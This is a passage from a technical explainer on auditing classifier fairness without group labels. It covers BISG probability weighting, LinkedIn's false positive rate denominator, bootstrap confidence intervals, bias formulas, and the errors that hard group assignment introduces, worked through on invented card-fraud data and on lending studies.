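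$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,\hat Y)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where p is each person's probability of belonging to b and p̄ is its average. The covariance in the numerator is positive if people with a high probability of belonging to b tend to be the ones whom the classifier flags. In the running data it is 0.009 and p̄ is 0.5, so the gap is 0.009/0.25, or 3.6 points. When p is the same for everybody, it cannot vary together with anything, and the covariance is zero.

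A gap of zero in the last row is therefore no evidence that the classifier treats the groups alike. Half the people in each neighbourhood are blue, so the 300 false positives could all be green customers or, equally well, all blue customers, which would make the true rates 30 per cent for b and 0 for a.

### The denominator in LinkedIn's false positive rate

LinkedIn's version of the weighted estimator has a different denominator. Badrinarayanan and colleagues call it the "model performance disparity estimator" and define it for a group j as

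$$\mu[j]=\frac{\sum_i P(R_i=j)\,f(Y_i,\hat Y_i)}{\sum_i P(R_i=j)}$$

where R is a member's race or ethnicity and f is some measure of how the model performed for that member. For the false positive rate, they set f to 1 for a false positive and to 0 otherwise.

Dividing by all members of the group makes the measure depend on the group's base rate as well as on the classifier. In the general form, this measure has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = (1 − Y)Ŷ.

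Suppose two groups of 1,000 people both have a false positive rate of 10 per cent. In the first group, 500 people are truly positive. The classifier wrongly flags 50 of the other 500, and LinkedIn's formula gives 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. In the second group, only 200 people are truly positive, so the classifier wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, and the formula gives 8 per cent. An auditor using the formula would report a gap of 3 percentage points even though the false positive rates are equal.

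The formula can also hide a real gap between the groups. If the false positive rate in the first group were 16 per cent, the classifier would wrongly flag 80 of its 500 truly negative people. The formula would then give 8 per cent for both groups, although a truly negative member of the first would be 1.6 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one of the second.

The correction is to put the factor 1 − Y back into the denominator:

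$$\mu_{\mathrm{FPR}}[j]=\frac{\sum_i P(R_i=j)\,(1-Y_i)\,\hat Y_i}{\sum_i P(R_i=j)\,(1-Y_i)}$$

This is the weighted false positive rate from the start of the section, written in LinkedIn's notation. Elzayn and colleagues include the same correction in their definition by summing only over people who meet the measure's condition (here, Y = 0). LinkedIn's formula gives the right answer if the auditor first removes everyone with Y = 1 from the data.

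The 2026 description of LinkedIn's system has the same denominator. Osoba and colleagues now call the measure "Equal Revocation of Opportunity" and describe it as a test of whether false flags burden all groups equally. Dividing by all members suits that purpose, but they still label the formula a false positive rate, so readers who compare it with false positive rates from other audits will be misled. The formula looks easy to change because LinkedIn's software sums the numerator and denominator separately, using a column of ones for the denominator. Replacing that column with 1 − Y should give the usual rate without any change to the encryption.

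Badrinarayanan and colleagues demonstrated their formula on invented performance data for a hypothetical classifier. The estimated rates were 121 false positives per 100,000 White members and 126 per 100,000 Black members.

This illustrates the calculation more than it tests it, as there were no true rates to compare the estimates with. Using the right denominator could even reverse the order of the two groups. If 50 per cent of the White members and 60 per cent of the Black members were truly negative, the false positive rates would be 0.242 per cent for White members and 0.210 per cent for Black members.

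The difference, 5 in 100,000, is also so small that even an auditor with perfect labels would need about 3.8 million members in each group to distinguish it from chance at the 95 per cent level. Badrinarayanan and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for the demonstration and listed better ways to quantify uncertainty as future work.

### Sampling error and the bootstrap

The issuer's 2,000 honest customers are a sample of the people on whom it might use the classifier, and another sample would give a somewhat different gap. The usual way to estimate this sampling error is the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the one the auditor has.

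For the running data, the auditor draws 2,000 customers at random from the 2,000, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some customers turn up twice or more and others not at all. Each customer brings along their own prediction and membership probability. Suppose the first draw contains 1,010 Northside customers, 190 of them flagged, and 990 Southside customers, 115 of them flagged. The weighted rates are then

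$$\frac{0.8\times190+0.2\times115}{0.8\times1010+0.2\times990}=17.4\%\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.2\times190+0.8\times115}{0.2\times1010+0.8\times990}=13.1\%$$

so the gap in this draw is 4.3 points. The auditor repeats the process, typically 1,000 times, and sorts the gaps. Cutting off the lowest 2.5 per cent and the highest 2.5 per cent leaves a 95 per cent confidence interval. For the running data it runs from about 1.7 to 5.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the 3.6-point estimate.

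This procedure assumes that customers are independent. If the data contain many families whose members share an address and a credit history, the auditor should draw whole families instead of individuals. Elzayn and colleagues also give a formula for the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) that makes resampling unnecessary in large samples.

LinkedIn also uses 1,000 draws, but Osoba and colleagues calculate an interval for each group's rate and treat a disparity as statistically significant only if the intervals do not overlap, which is a demanding standard. In the running data, the intervals are about 14.9 to 18.7 per cent for b and 11.5 to 14.9 per cent for a, so they just touch. With half as many customers and the same rates, they would clearly overlap (14.0 to 19.6 and 10.8 to 15.6), yet the interval for the gap would be about 1.0 to 6.2 points, still excluding zero.

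Two groups' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant, and weighting makes this more likely. Every customer counts partly towards both groups, so a draw with unusually many false positives tends to raise both rates together. Much of that increase cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other, but it still widens each group's interval.

In the recommendation audit, LinkedIn found that the intervals of all the groups overlapped at the 96 per cent level and classified the bias as low. This overlap is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds. LinkedIn already calculates every group's score in each draw, so it could get an interval for the gap between any two groups by subtracting one score from the other in each draw and then sorting the differences.

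### What the bootstrap leaves out

In the ordinary bootstrap, each person's membership probability stays the same from draw to draw, as if the auditor knew it exactly. But the probabilities are themselves estimates, and different data would have given different ones. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "dual bootstrap" that includes this uncertainty. For each draw, the auditor also resamples the data behind the probabilities, re-estimates them and uses the new values to calculate the gap.

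Both methods were tested on simulated data with a known true gap. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true gap in about 95 per cent of runs. When the probability model was trained on only 100 people and the audit covered 5,000, the ordinary bootstrap's interval contained the true gap in 54 per cent of runs. The dual bootstrap's interval contained it in 94 per cent, but was about ten times as wide.

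The ordinary bootstrap did worse with a larger audit sample. With 100 people to learn from in both cases, its success rate fell from 81 per cent for an audit of 100 people to 66 per cent for an audit of 1,000. A larger audit narrows the interval but does not reduce the errors in the probabilities.

BISG is much less vulnerable to this problem because it is a simple model built on census data about millions of people. The Census Bureau doesn't publish the individual survey answers behind its neighbourhood figures, so Lu and colleagues could not resample them. Instead, they used the Bureau's estimates of uncertainty to generate plausible alternative figures. Accounting for this uncertainty made almost no difference to the standard errors for most groups in a simulated national sample.

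American Indians and Alaska Natives were the exception, and their standard error fell from 0.18 to 0.11. The survey recorded none of them in most small neighbourhoods, so everyone who lives there normally gets a weight of zero for this group. Allowing for the chance that the survey missed somebody gives these residents some weight, which enlarges the effective sample. That helped in the simulation because the outcome was unrelated to race. In a real audit, the residents given this extra weight might have quite different outcomes from the group, and the standard error could rise instead.

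Auditors who train their own probability model should be more careful. Lu and colleagues trained one on the records of 80,000 US primary care patients and used it to estimate how common asthma, obesity and diabetes were in each group among 20,000 others. For Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients, the two bootstraps gave intervals of about the same width. For American Indian, multiracial and "other" patients, who were few in the training data, the dual bootstrap's intervals were much wider, sometimes twice as wide.

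Even the dual bootstrap doesn't account for uncertainty about who belongs to which group. This shows most clearly when everyone has the same known probability of membership. The two groups then have identical estimated rates in every draw, so the confidence interval for the gap runs from zero to zero. This interval appears to rule out any disparity, but the audit provides no information about the disparity.

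Small groups can come close to this extreme. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 honest customers belong to a third group and the auditor can only give everybody a probability of 0.01. The weighted false positive rate for the group is 15 per cent, the same as for everyone else, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the auditor had labels and found a rate of 15 per cent among the 20 members, the margin would be about 16 points. The weighted estimate looks ten times as precise because it averages over 2,000 people, nearly all of whom belong to other groups. BISG's probabilities for American Indians and Alaska Natives are only slightly better than this.

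Resampling also does not remove statistical bias, because the estimate from each resample has the same bias. For the original 300 customers, the weighted gap in false positive rates is 10.8 points and the true gap is 14. If the issuer had 300,000 customers in the same proportions, the bootstrap would give an interval of about 10.6 to 11.0 points, which does not contain the true gap.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether bias or sampling error deserves more attention. Lu and colleagues think that bias is probably the main source of error in BISG. In simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues, with samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people, sampling error was usually the larger problem, except where the outcome depended strongly on group membership in ways that the proxy variables did not capture. These views are compatible, because Lu and colleagues compared bias with the uncertainty in BISG's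 probabilities, not with the sampling error of a small audit. A card issuer with millions of customers can largely ignore sampling error for its large groups and should worry about bias. For a group making up less than 1 per cent of a sample of a few thousand, sampling error may be so large that correcting the bias would hardly help.

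## When the weighted estimate is wrong, and in which direction

For the original 300 customers, the weighted estimator gives a gap in false positive rates of 10.8 points when the true gap is 14, but it gets the gap in overall error rates exactly right. This happens because the argument for the estimator relies on two assumptions that can fail separately.

### The argument for weighting

An auditor without labels knows neither how many honest customers are blue nor how many of those the classifier flags, but can reason as follows:

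1. In each neighbourhood, the share of honest customers who are blue equals the membership probability.
2. Among honest customers in the same neighbourhood, the classifier flags blue and green customers equally often.
3. So each neighbourhood's honest blue customers number the probability times its honest customers, and its blue false positives number the probability times its false positives. Adding up over neighbourhoods and dividing gives the weighted estimator.

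The same two premises apply to other proxies and error measures. The first is that the group probabilities are calibrated among the people in the measure's denominator. The second is that, among people in the denominator with the same values of the proxy variables, errors are unrelated to group. With BISG, those variables are surname and place.

In the running data, the two premises imply that Northside has 800 honest blue customers, of whom the classifier flags 18 per cent (144), and that Southside has 200, of whom it flags 12 per cent (24). In total, it flags 168 out of 1,000, or 16.8 per cent, which matches the weighted estimate.

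The second premise allows the classifier to treat the groups unequally overall. Chen and colleagues point out that a gap can exist between two groups even when neighbours fare the same, an instance of Simpson's paradox. If both premises hold, the 3.6-point gap is real and comes entirely from where people live.

### Calibration among the people in the denominator

Northside's probability of 0.8 can be correct across all customers but wrong among the honest ones if the groups have different base rates.

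Suppose a neighbourhood of 100 people is 80 per cent blue and 20 per cent green, and that half of its blue people and a fifth of its green people are truly positive. Of the 56 truly negative people, 40 are blue, or 71 per cent. Of the 44 truly positive people, 40 are blue, or 91 per cent. A 0.8 probability of being blue is therefore right for a selection rate, too high for a false positive rate and too low for a false negative rate.

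An auditor who knows both base rates can correct for this with Bayes' rule. The odds of being blue are 4 to 1 among all residents. Multiplying them by 0.5/0.8, the ratio of the two groups' truly negative shares, gives 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71 per cent. But base rates by group are hard to get without labels. Elzayn and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a labelled subset, for example by regressing reported membership on the original probability and using the predictions instead. For a false positive rate, the auditor should use only the truly negative people in the subset.

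A difference in base rates between groups is enough to make BISG's average errors differ between people with and without the outcome. If the base rates of one half and one fifth held in every neighbourhood, addresses would be unrelated to the true outcome within either group, yet the right probability would still fall from 80 to 71 per cent. In an audit of a model that predicts osteoporosis, Wastvedt and colleagues assumed that BISG's average errors were the same for women with and without the disease. They argued that osteoporosis should be unrelated to having an unusual name for one's group or living where one's group is a minority. That may well be true, but it doesn't justify the assumption, because osteoporosis rates differ between racial groups.

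How much this distorts the estimates depends on its pattern. Suppose the same two base rates hold throughout the running data, and the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are right for customers in general. Blue customers then make up 71 per cent of honest customers in Northside and 14 per cent in Southside. If the second premise still holds, the true false positive rates are 17.05 and 13.49 per cent, while the estimates are 16.8 and 13.2. Both estimates are slightly low, but the estimated gap of 3.6 points is close to the true gap of 3.56.

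Probabilities that exaggerate the difference between neighbourhoods distort the estimate more. If honest customers were really 70 per cent blue in Northside and 30 per cent blue in Southside, the true gap would be only 2.4 points.

### Errors that differ between neighbours

Now suppose the probabilities are perfectly calibrated but the second premise is false. The classifier wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest blue customers and 10 per cent of honest green customers, wherever they live. In Northside it flags 160 of the 800 blue customers and 20 of the 200 green ones, for a total of 180. In Southside it flags 40 of the 200 blue customers and 80 of the 800 green ones, for a total of 120.

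These are exactly the counts in the running data, so the estimated gap is still 3.6 points. The true gap is 10.

The estimator splits each neighbourhood's false positives between the groups according to their shares of its population. It assigns 144 of Northside's 180 false positives to the blue group, but the true number is 160. It assigns 24 of Southside's 120 to the blue group, but the true number is 40. In total, it shifts 32 false positives from the blue group to the green group, which lowers the blue group's estimated false positive rate by 3.2 percentage points and raises the green group's by the same amount.

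Other differences between neighbours fit the same counts. Every row below has 180 false positives in Northside, 120 in Southside, and a weighted gap of 3.6 points.

| Blue minus green, within each neighbourhood | Blue rate (Northside, Southside) | Green rate (Northside, Southside) | True overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20%, 20% | 10%, 10% | 10.0 points |
| 5 points | 19%, 16% | 14%, 11% | 6.8 points |
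| 0 points | 18%, 12% | 18%, 12% | 3.6 points |
| −5 points | 17%, 8% | 22%, 13% | 0.4 points |
| −10 points | 16%, 4% | 26%, 14% | −2.8 points |

When blue customers fare worse than their green neighbours, the weighted estimate understates how much worse they fare overall, and when they fare better than those neighbours, it makes their overall position look worse than it is. In the last row, the estimated difference has the wrong sign.

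Chen and colleagues use a hypothetical lender to show how an overestimate could arise. The lender has 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood, 70 of them from an advantaged group, and 100 in a poor neighbourhood, 30 of them from that group. It favours disadvantaged applicants in both places. In the rich neighbourhood it approves 80 per cent of them and 70 per cent of advantaged applicants, and in the poor neighbourhood it approves 30 per cent of them and 20 per cent of advantaged applicants. Overall it still approves 55 per cent of advantaged applicants and 45 per cent of disadvantaged ones, because most disadvantaged applicants live in the poor neighbourhood, where approval rates are lower. The weighted estimates are 59.2 and 40.8 per cent, which gives an estimated gap of 18.4 points when the true gap is 10.

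The estimator got the overall error rate right for the original 300 customers because blue and green customers in the same neighbourhood have the same overall error rate. In Northside the classifier misclassifies 32 of 120 blue customers and 8 of 30 green ones, which is 26.7 per cent of each group. In Southside it misclassifies 16.7 per cent of each group. Blue customers have more false positives and fewer false negatives than their green neighbours, and here the two differences happen to cancel.

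### The bias as a covariance

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For two yes-or-no facts, it is the share of people for whom both are true minus the share expected if the facts were unrelated. In Northside, under the 20 and 10 per cent rates, 16 per cent of honest customers are blue and flagged. If colour and flags were unrelated, that share would be 0.8 × 0.18, or 14.4 per cent, so the covariance is 0.16 − 0.144 = 0.016. In Southside it is 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.12, which is also 0.016.

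Chen and colleagues proved that the bias depends only on this covariance, provided that the probabilities are correct. Their result concerns average decisions, such as approval rates. Write I for the indicator I(A = b) and p for the probability of being blue given the proxy variables Z. In a large sample, the weighted rate and the true rate approach

$$\frac{E[\,p\,\hat Y\,]}{P(A=b)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{E[\,I\,\hat Y\,]}{P(A=b)}$$

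The denominators are equal because correct probabilities average out to the group's true share. Among people with the same Z, p is a constant equal to the average of I, so the average of pŶ is the average of I times the average of Ŷ. The average of IŶ differs from that by the covariance of I and Ŷ. Averaging over all values of Z and subtracting gives

$$\text{weighted rate}-\text{true rate}=-\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(I,\hat Y\mid Z)\big]}{P(A=b)}$$

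Elzayn and colleagues extended this to error rates by restricting every term to the people in the denominator. They also combined the two groups' biases into one formula for the gap. For false positive rates it is

$$\text{weighted gap}-\text{true gap}=-\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(I,\hat Y\mid p,\,Y=0)\,\big|\,Y=0\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(I\mid Y=0)}$$

The variance in the denominator is the product of the blue and green shares among truly negative people, which is 0.25 in the running data. The bias is −0.016/0.25, or −6.4 points, which is the difference between 10 and 3.6.

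This version compares people who have the same probability, whether or not they have the same surname and address. The second premise is therefore stricter than necessary. Differences between neighbours don't bias the estimate if they average out. For example, honest blue customers might have a false positive rate 5 points higher than their green neighbours' in Northside and 5 points lower in Southside.

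If the difference between neighbours is the same everywhere, the covariance in each neighbourhood is p(1 − p) times that difference. In both sets of invented data, p(1 − p) is 0.16, so the bias is 0.16/0.25, or 64 per cent, of the difference between neighbours and has the opposite sign. For the original 300 customers, the classifier flags honest blue customers 5 points more often than their green neighbours, so the weighted estimate of the gap in false positive rates is 10.8 points instead of 14, which is 3.2 points too low. The classifier misses fraud by blue customers 10 points less often than fraud by their green neighbours, so the estimated gap in false negative rates is −3.6 points instead of −10, which is 6.4 points too high.

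More informative proxy variables reduce the bias. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, it would be 19 per cent of the difference between neighbours.

### A formula that allows for miscalibration

Elzayn and colleagues prove that the algebra of Chen's formula carries over to error rates, contrary to Wastvedt and colleagues' objection that the formula cannot be used for them because its denominator contains neither the ground truth nor the prediction. However, the assumption that the probabilities are calibrated may not carry over.

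Wastvedt and colleagues give a formula that does not need this assumption. It uses membership errors: a person's probability of being in the group, minus 1 if they are in it and minus 0 if they are not. Let ε be the average membership error among people whom the measure counts, and ε′ the average among the rest of the denominator. For a false positive rate, these are the false positives and the true negatives (honest customers whom the classifier did not flag). The bias of the weighted rate for group b is then

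$$\hat\nu_W(b)-\nu(b)\;\to\;\frac{(1-\nu_W)\,\nu\,\varepsilon-\nu_W\,(1-\nu)\,\varepsilon'}{P(A=b\mid h_1=1)}$$

where ν is the rate for everyone, ν_W is the weighted rate for group b, and the denominator is the group's true share of the people with h₁ = 1.

The running data, with true rates of 20 and 10 per cent, provide a check. There are 300 false positives. Their probabilities of being blue average 168/300, or 0.560, but 200 of them are blue, so ε = 0.560 − 0.667 = −0.107. The 1,700 true negatives have an average probability of 832/1,700, or 0.489, and 800 of them are blue, so ε′ = 0.489 − 0.471 = +0.019. With ν = 0.15, ν_W = 0.168 and a blue share of one half, the bias is

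$$\frac{0.832\times0.15\times(-0.107)-0.168\times0.85\times0.019}{0.5}\approx-0.032$$

The weighted rate is 3.2 points too low, so the true rate is 16.8 + 3.2 = 20 per cent, as it should be.

The formula also shows why unequal base rates caused so little bias in the earlier example. The probabilities were too high for both false positives and true negatives, by an average of 0.077 and 0.075 respectively, so the two terms nearly cancel and leave a bias of about −0.2 points. Membership errors cause the most bias when they have opposite signs in the two cells, because their effects then add up.

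Nobody can calculate ε and ε′ without labels, though an auditor can try out plausible values, as a later section describes.

### When the proxy variables include the model's inputs

Chen and colleagues note that the second premise holds automatically if the proxy variables include all the inputs of the model under audit. Everyone with the same proxy variables then gets the same prediction, so among those people the prediction cannot covary with group. They demonstrated this on mortgage data with simulated approvals that depended only on an applicant's income bracket. When they used income as the proxy variable for race, the weighted estimates matched the true values.

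This is a good argument for selection rates, but it is not sufficient for error rates, because they also depend on true outcomes, which can differ between people with identical inputs.

Suppose a classifier sorts customers into two types. It flags all 1,000 customers of the first type, who are 80 per cent blue, and none of the 1,000 of the second, who are 20 per cent blue. The auditor knows everyone's type and has the correct probabilities of being blue, 0.8 and 0.2. In each type, half of the blue customers and a fifth of the green customers are truly positive.

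| Measure | True rates (blue, green) | True gap | Weighted rates (blue, green) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 80%, 20% | 60 points | 80%, 20% | 60 points |
| False positive rate | 80%, 20% | 60 points | 75.2%, 15.9% | 59.3 points |
| Positive predictive value | 50%, 20% | 30 points | 44%, 44% | 0 points |

The estimated selection rates are exactly right. For the false positive rates, the second premise holds but the first fails, because blue people make up only 71 per cent of the truly negative customers of the first type. For the positive predictive values, the first premise holds, because the probability of 0.8 is correct for flagged customers, but the second fails, because flagged blue customers are more often truly positive than flagged green ones. Since every flagged customer has the same probability, the estimator gives both groups the same positive predictive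 value, although the true values differ by 30 points.

Both premises would hold for every measure if group membership gave no further information about the true outcome once the inputs were known. This is an assumption about people, so knowing exactly how the model works does not establish it.

The condition is also hard to meet. BISG uses surname and place, while a credit model may use income, debts and payment history. To calculate membership probabilities from all of these variables, an auditor would need data that include both the variables and each person's group.

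### Bias compared with sampling error

In simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues, sampling error was usually larger than bias in the weighted false negative rate of a group that made up about 47 per cent of the population. With samples of 2,000 people, bias was larger only when group membership had close to the strongest effect they tried on the true outcome, beyond what the proxy variables captured. Effects of that strength were about as large as the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in one of the model's inputs.

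This ranking is probably due in part to good proxy variables. The paper's default settings give the membership probabilities an AUC close to 1, which keeps bias small.

In the running data, where the AUC is 0.80, bias exceeds the margin of error much sooner. With 2,000 honest customers, the 95 per cent margin of error for the gap is about 1.9 points. Each point of difference between neighbours causes 0.64 points of bias, so bias exceeds the margin once neighbours differ by more than 3 points. With 20,000 customers, a difference of 1 point is enough.

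### Evidence from lending and voting

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) argue in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* that the second premise is unsound in most fair-lending audits, because race is related to loan approval in many ways, especially through economic differences that surname and address do not fully capture. They also summarise Chen's result as showing systematic underestimation. This is too strong, because the formula allows errors in both directions, although underestimates do seem to be usual in lending.

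Chen and colleagues tested the estimator on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record applicants' self-reported race. Their only proxy variable was the census tract, a small statistical area. The weighted estimator understated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants. This matches the formula, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The estimator understated the gap between White and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants only very slightly, since far fewer people lived in tracts where White applicants had the higher approval rate of the two groups. Some of the error may come from a violation of the first premise, because the probabilities described all adults in a tract rather than mortgage applicants.

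Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found a large underestimate in small-business lending. They studied applications made between 2017 and 2019 through Lendio, an online loan marketplace. Lendio's data do not include race, so they used image software to classify about 12,000 applicants as Black or non-Black from photographs, mostly on LinkedIn, and checked the results by hand. They then compared approval rates based on these labels with rates based on BISG.

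| Comparison | Gap using photographs | Gap using BISG |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Black minus Black | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| White minus Black | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |

BISG understated the first gap by 43 per cent. Fisher and colleagues quote the result as 1.4 against 2.3 points, but those two figures come from different comparisons.

They also describe it as a result of the weighted estimator, which is nearly right. For these figures, Greenwald and colleagues gave each applicant a random label, so that someone with a 20 per cent probability of being Black had a 20 per cent chance of being counted as Black. Over many applicants, this gives the same approval rates on average as weighting, with some noise, so the bias is the same.

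The approval rates behind the first comparison show the second premise failing:

| | Black in photograph | Non-Black in photograph |
|---|---|---|
| BISG label Black | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| BISG label non-Black | 6.7% | 8.5% |

If approval were unrelated to race among applicants with the same probability, the two columns would be much closer. Applicants with the same label can have different probabilities, so this is only a rough check.

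The benchmark is also imperfect. Photographs show how others are likely to perceive a person's race, which may matter more for discrimination than self-reported race but can differ from it. Among recipients of pandemic relief loans who had reported their race, the photograph-based measure had a correlation of 0.87 with self-reported race, compared with at most 0.52 for BISG. Only a small and probably unrepresentative share of Lendio applicants had usable photographs.

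Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders may be adapting to audits based on BISG. In their model, a lender under pressure to close the measured gap approves more applicants with a high BISG probability of being Black, whatever their actual race. The gap between Black and non-Black applicants with the same probability does not change. When the measured gap reaches zero, a true gap of 1.1 points remains. This is a serious concern for any regulator that announces its method in advance. But the Lendio figures are weak evidence that lenders have adapted, because the model also produces an underestimate without regulation (3.6 points measured, 4.4 true).

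The direction of the error is less predictable for a single lender. Greenwald and colleagues compared approval rates for Black applicants at 101 lenders, this time weighting applicants by their probabilities. The difference between the photograph-based and weighted rates averaged close to zero but varied widely in both directions. Banks tended to look better under BISG than with photographs, while online lenders tended to look worse. Some lenders had little more than ten applications, so much of this variation could be chance. Even so, an auditor of one lender should not assume that the true gap is larger than the weighted one.

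All these tests measure approval rates, and error rates could behave differently. If economic differences between neighbours affect both who gets a loan and who repays it, comparing only people who would repay may remove part of the difference or reverse it.

Elzayn and colleagues trained models to predict who would vote in the 2016 US election in six Southern states where voters report their race, and compared Black with non-Black voters. In every state, the weighted gaps in selection rates, false positive rates and true positive rates were no larger than the true gaps, allowing for sampling error.

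## What changes when each person is assigned to one group

Instead of weighting, many auditors put a customer with a 0.8 probability of being blue in the blue group and then run the ordinary per-group comparison. In 2019, Chen and colleagues described this method, called hard assignment, as the usual approach. It is convenient because it works with any software that accepts a column of group labels. But it has a source of error that weighting lacks, and it can make the estimated gap too large for one classifier and too small for another.

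### Highest probability or a cut-off

The highest-probability rule assigns each person to the group with the largest membership probability. Someone with probabilities of 0.45 for White, 0.40 for Black and 0.15 for Hispanic counts as White. A cut-off rule assigns people to a group only if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a value the auditor chooses, which is at least 0.5. This rule would exclude the same person from the audit because none of their probabilities is above 0.5. The people it excludes are mostly those who live in racially mixed areas or whose name and address are associated with different groups.

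Assigning each person to their most probable group keeps everyone in the data but overcounts large groups. If a hundred people each have a 0.6 probability of being White and 0.4 of being Black, the rule counts all of them as White, though only about 60 are. Chasalow and colleagues assigned Florida voters this way, using BISG, and got a White share 5.8 percentage points too high and a Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities instead cut the mean error across five groups from 2.3 to 1.0 points. The rule can also assign almost everyone in a small group to other groups. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on inferring race for fair-lending analysis, cites an overall error rate of 15.1 per cent for BISG on Florida voters, but 99 per cent for voters in the "Other" category.

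LinkedIn's auditing system never assigns members to a group, as a matter of privacy. Osoba and colleagues also point out that assignment causes more error than using the probabilities.

### The invented data with assigned groups

With any cut-off from 0.5 to just under 0.8, the card issuer assigns all 1,000 honest Northside customers to the blue group and all 1,000 honest Southside customers to the green group. The estimated false positive rates are therefore the neighbourhood rates, 18 and 12 per cent, and the gap is 6 percentage points. With a cut-off of 0.8 or more, the issuer assigns nobody to either group, so it has no estimate.

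The six-point gap that assignment gives is too small if the classifier's errors depend only on group, which makes the true gap 10 points, and too large if they depend only on neighbourhood, which makes it 3.6. Assignment is exactly right if the classifier flags honest blue customers 3.75 points more often than honest green customers in the same neighbourhood. It is closer to the truth than weighting whenever that difference exceeds about 1.9 points, but an auditor without group labels can't measure the difference.

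Both kinds of error can occur in a single audit. For the original 300 customers, the gaps (blue minus green, in percentage points) are:

| Measure | With labels | Weighted | Assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 14.0 | 10.8 | 18.0 |
| False negative rate | −10.0 | −3.6 | −6.0 |
| Positive predictive value | −13.2 | −11.3 | −19.2 |
| Selection rate | 12.7 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| Overall error rate | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

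Assigning each person to one group exaggerates four of the gaps and understates the gap in false negative rates. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that the classifier's main fault is flagging honest blue customers, and would underestimate how much more often it misses fraud on green accounts.

### Two sources of error

Chen and colleagues traced the error to two sources. The people assigned to the blue group include some green customers, whose results dilute the blue rate. The blue group also loses members who live elsewhere, and those who remain may not be typical. With two groups, the formula in their paper simplifies to

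$$\text{assigned rate}-\text{true rate}=w\,(r_{\text{out}}-r_{\text{in}})+m\,(r_{\text{in}}-r_{\text{missed}})$$

Here w is the share of people assigned to the group who don't belong to it, and m is the share of the group's members whom the auditor did not assign to it. The three rates are for non-members assigned to the group (r_out), members assigned to it (r_in) and members not assigned to it (r_missed).

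In the running data, w and m are both 0.2. If errors depend only on group, the second term is zero and the first is 0.2 × (10 − 20). The blue rate is then 2 points too low and the green rate 2 points too high, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If errors depend only on neighbourhood, the first term is zero and the second is 0.2 × (18 − 12). The blue rate is then 1.2 points too high and the green rate 1.2 points too low, so the gap grows from 3.6 points to 6.

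A hypothetical example in the same paper shows how large the second term can get. A lender approves all 100 applicants in a high-income neighbourhood, 70 of whom belong to the advantaged group, and rejects all 100 in a low-income neighbourhood, 30 of whom belong to that group. It therefore approves 70 of the 100 advantaged applicants and 30 of the 100 others, a gap of 40 percentage points. Under hard assignment, everyone in the high-income neighbourhood counts as advantaged and everyone in the low-income one as disadvantaged, so the measured gap is 100 points. Weighting by probability gives the correct 40 because applicants in the same neighbourhood all get the same decision.

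The two terms have opposite signs when a group does worse than its neighbours and also lives mainly in places where everyone does worse, and the same sign when a lender favours disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood. The lender described earlier is of the second kind. Its true gap is 10 points, the weighted estimate is 18.4 points, and hard assignment gives an estimate of 46 points.

Raising the cut-off makes the assigned groups purer, which reduces w, but it leaves out more of each group's members, which increases m. A stricter cut-off can therefore misassign fewer people and still give a worse estimate of the gap. Suppose the card issuer also has 1,000 honest customers in Midtown, which is 60 per cent blue. The classifier flags 150 of them, and within each of the three neighbourhoods it flags blue and green customers at the same rate. The true gap is 2.4 points. With a cut-off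 of 0.5, Midtown counts as blue and the estimate is 4.5 points. With a cut-off of 0.7, Midtown is left out and the estimate is 6 points.

### The test on mortgage applications

Congressional Republicans and others attacked the use of BISG in the Ally case, partly because studies of mortgage data had found that it exaggerated racial gaps. Chen and colleagues wanted to explain the exaggeration. They used the same 17 million or so mortgage applications they had used to test weighting, again with the census tract as the only proxy. They assigned applicants to groups using probability cut-offs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and compared the resulting approval rates with those based on self-reported race.

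Assignment understated the approval rates of Black and Hispanic applicants and got the White rate about right, so it overstated the gaps between each of these groups and White applicants. Weighting understated these gaps. Raising the cut-off tended to increase the overstatement, and it also left more people out. At a cut-off of 0.5, 6.5 per cent of applicants were not assigned to a group, compared with 63 per cent at 0.9.

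The second source of error explains most of this overstatement. At a cut-off of 0.9, the estimate for Black applicants describes only people in tracts that are more than 90 per cent Black. Lenders approved Black applicants less often in these tracts than elsewhere, which inflated the estimated gap. Within these tracts, they approved White applicants more often than Black applicants, which reduced the estimated gap, but not by enough to offset the overstatement.

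The 0.5 cut-off produced a smaller error because two larger errors partly cancelled. They may not cancel elsewhere, so this result doesn't show that 0.5 is the best cut-off. For the gap between White and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, assignment could produce an overestimate or an underestimate, depending on the cut-off. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Asian and Pacific Islander applicants living in more mixed areas and having incomes closer to those of White applicants.

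For Black and Hispanic applicants, the true gap lay between the weighted and assigned estimates. An auditor still can't safely report the two as the ends of a range, because the true gap can fall outside them. In the running data, if errors depend only on group, the estimates are 3.6 and 6 points and the true gap is 10.

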